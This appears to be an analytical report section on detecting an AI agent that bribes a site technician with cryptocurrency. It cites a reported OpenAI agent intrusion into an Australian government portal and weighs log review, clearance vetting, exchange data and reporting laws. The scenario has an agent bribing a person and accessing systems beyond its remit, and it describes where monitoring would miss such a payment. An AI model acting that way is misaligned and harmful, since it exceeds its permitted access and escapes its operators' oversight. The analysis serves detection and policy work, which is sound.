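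Services Australia, the victim, didn't discover the breach itself either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to examine why government systems had missed the access. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. The owner of the guarded site would have less chance than Services Australia of detecting the wrongdoing, because a payment to the technician's private wallet doesn't touch the site's computers.

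Before the site's owner could learn of the payment from the operator, the operator would have to keep the logs, search them, recognise the payment as a bribe and tell somebody. Even if each of these four steps succeeded 80 percent of the time, the owner would hear about fewer than half of such payments:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41

OpenAI completed all four, but few operators could afford to do the same. In the week before Kwon's testimony, the company said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data with around 7,000 specialised processors, for more than $500,000 a day, or 25 times the technician's bribe. A search for payments should be much cheaper, since an agent can't pay anyone without sending a request to its wallet, and those requests are a small part of what it writes. An operator could compare a list of them with the ledger in an afternoon. To judge whether 5,000 USDT sent to an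 unknown address was a bribe, the operator would still have to read the messages around the payment.

The operator's first account of its logs may also be wrong. OpenAI wrote in an email on 10 September that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. But the statement that IT-Online reproduces, published 18 days later, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The company may have learned more in between, but a prosecutor who relied on the email would have had an important fact wrong. Investigators therefore need the logs as well as the operator's summary of them.

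*How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026) apologises for the company's slow response. Kwon explained that the company had wanted to learn more before contacting those affected, and conceded that a warning with partial information would have been better. The Australian agency learned of the intrusion 84 days after it happened. A delay like that could be dangerous in a bribery case, because a bribed technician would still have access to the alarms throughout.

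OpenAI now says its monitoring would detect similar activity immediately and page staff. According to Infobae, Kwon claimed that real-time alarms had already allowed OpenAI to tell the New South Wales government about another improper access within 48 hours. However, OpenAI's statement lists its models' access to the state's crime statistics bureau among the cases found in the August review. If Kwon meant the same incident, a live alarm did not detect it. The alarms also respond to unexpected internet use, whereas a payment from a wallet the operator gave the agent might look normal.

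### What security-clearance monitoring collects

Personnel records, unlike the ledger, can be searched by a worker's name. The United States monitors people with security clearances throughout their time in the job. *Continuous Vetting*, from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, says that automated checks draw on public records and on criminal, terrorism and financial databases. The checks produce alerts about matters including financial activity, credit and foreign travel. Staff decide whether an alert is valid, and investigators then gather facts. The agency may help the person with a problem, or suspend or revoke the clearance.

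Two official notices describe the financial data in more detail. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *SORN NCSC 03* mentions credit bureau data and commercial records that include tax information. The Department of Defense's *DUSDI 02 DoD* adds IRS information about income tax returns. If the technician held a clearance, vetting staff might therefore learn of the sale of 12,000 USDT from a tax return. If the technician declared the proceeds as freelance income, vetting staff might ask about an undisclosed second job, but not about a bribe.

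Credit data could make a bribed worker look less suspicious. Unpaid debts can draw attention to a worker, and one who pays them off with a bribe will have a better credit report afterwards. An alert is more likely before the bribe, when the worker is short of money and easier to corrupt.

Reports of suspicious transactions may be the most useful source. In 2022 DCSA said it would add suspicious financial activity to the monitoring. If this covers reports from exchanges, continuous vetting could find a report on the technician sooner than ordinary policing would, because it searches for the names of all enrolled workers. Police may not read the report until somebody searches for the name. Either way, the exchange would first have to find the deposit suspicious.

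Declared accounts are a weaker source. A records schedule from the National Archives shows that background files cover foreign financial interests, including those of a spouse or partner. But Taxes for Expats' *Crypto FBAR 2026* explains that Americans don't have to report a foreign account that holds only virtual currency on the FBAR, the annual form for foreign accounts. FinCEN said in Notice 2020-2 that it intended to end this exemption, but Western CPE, which trains tax professionals, points out that the notice gave no date.

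It is unclear whether any vetting programme screens workers' cryptocurrency addresses. The official descriptions don't list addresses as a category, but "financial" could cover them, and an agency might prefer not to publish such a check.

Patrick Yaroch's thefts suggest what monitoring can miss. He had access to a classified FBI database, so he presumably held a clearance, but the published accounts mention no alert about the money that reached his bank. This is weak evidence, because there may have been a secret alert and the FBI may vet its agents differently. The monitoring does not cover a technician at a private site who needs no clearance.

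### Measures that would raise the odds

Employers could require workers in sensitive jobs to declare their addresses, and software could then watch for unexplained payments. With 200 workers instead of a million wallets, a security team could check every alert. Workers would lose a lot of privacy, because an address can show anyone who obtains the list years of past payments and every future one, including gifts, medical bills and political donations. The main weakness is that workers may leave out the address that receives illicit payments. The Basel Institute on Governance warns that officials who want to hide wealth may omit cryptocurrency from their asset declarations. A duty to declare would still help if police later found the technician's undeclared wallet, because the employer could act on the false declaration without having to prove what the money was for.

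Exchanges could share more data. A vetting agency might, for example, ask them whether an enrolled worker has an account and how much has gone into it. In Britain, exchanges report totals and keep the addresses. This limits what the government sees about people it doesn't suspect, but a tax official who notices an odd total has to ask the exchange for the address. Reporting individual payments would be faster, but it would give the state a detailed financial record of every customer, nearly all of them innocent, and give thieves a valuable database to steal. Neither approach covers the 8,000 USDT that the technician never sends to an exchange.

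Police might also learn who set up an agent from records held by wallet companies, server hosts and AI companies. Governments could require these providers to verify customers and keep records for a fixed period. A provider's copy would be especially useful if the operator had destroyed its own. But a long retention period would also preserve the private questions and purchases of people who use agents for ordinary errands. The main gap in such a rule is an agent that holds its own key and runs on its operator's computers, because there may be no wallet company or host to ask. Even when a provider has the right record, police need an address, an account or a date to request it.

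An operator could review its own logs more often, with a person checking each payment to a new recipient above, say, 500 dollars. If the check came before the transfer, it would stop an agent from paying the technician on its own initiative. A later check would reveal the payment within days. However, reviewers would have to read some users' messages, and the number of records can be large. Infobae reports that Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, told the Australian inquiry it had examined hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic found no similar cases on Australian sites.

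Log review has a gap because an operator may have good reason to stay silent. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that telling victims was at their discretion, and both said they would welcome a legal duty, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. In November 2026 Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review and promised legislation in 2027, with a regulator that can impose significant penalties. The recommendations themselves are worded more cautiously. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes a recommendation that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review itself creates no duty.

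The proposed duty would cover cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that an AI system's users did not intend. It might therefore apply if the agent decided to bribe the technician, but not if the operator told it to. The review also asks for options for a "failure to prevent" offence. If lawmakers extended that offence to bribery, prosecutors might not have to show that the operator wanted the payment. A parliamentary committee wants independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). That could reveal incidents that an operator does not report, but it would not cover the many smaller firms that only run agents.

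Colleagues can notice things that no database contains, such as a technician volunteering for night shifts or asking about alarms in another building. But encouraging them to report such behavior can make a workplace suspicious and needlessly expose someone's illness, divorce or debts. There is little public evidence on how often these reports reveal bribes. American vetting officials put more emphasis on workers reporting their own problems. In the 960th Cyberspace Wing's *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting*, one official calls this "a critical piece of continuous vetting" and says that a person who comes forward would most likely receive some help. A technician with debts might then ask for help instead of taking a bribe.

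Reports of the offer itself could matter more with an AI payer than with a human one. A foreign government's report exposed Jonathan Toebbe before he received any payment. A human briber usually approaches somebody they have reason to trust, while an agent could write to every technician it finds online. Suppose that one worker in five would report such a message. If the agent wrote to five workers who decided independently, the chance of at least one report would be about 67 percent:

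1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

The site's owner would then know that somebody was trying to buy access, and could question the others and preserve the messages. If the agent wrote only to the technician, and the technician said yes, the owner would get no such warning.
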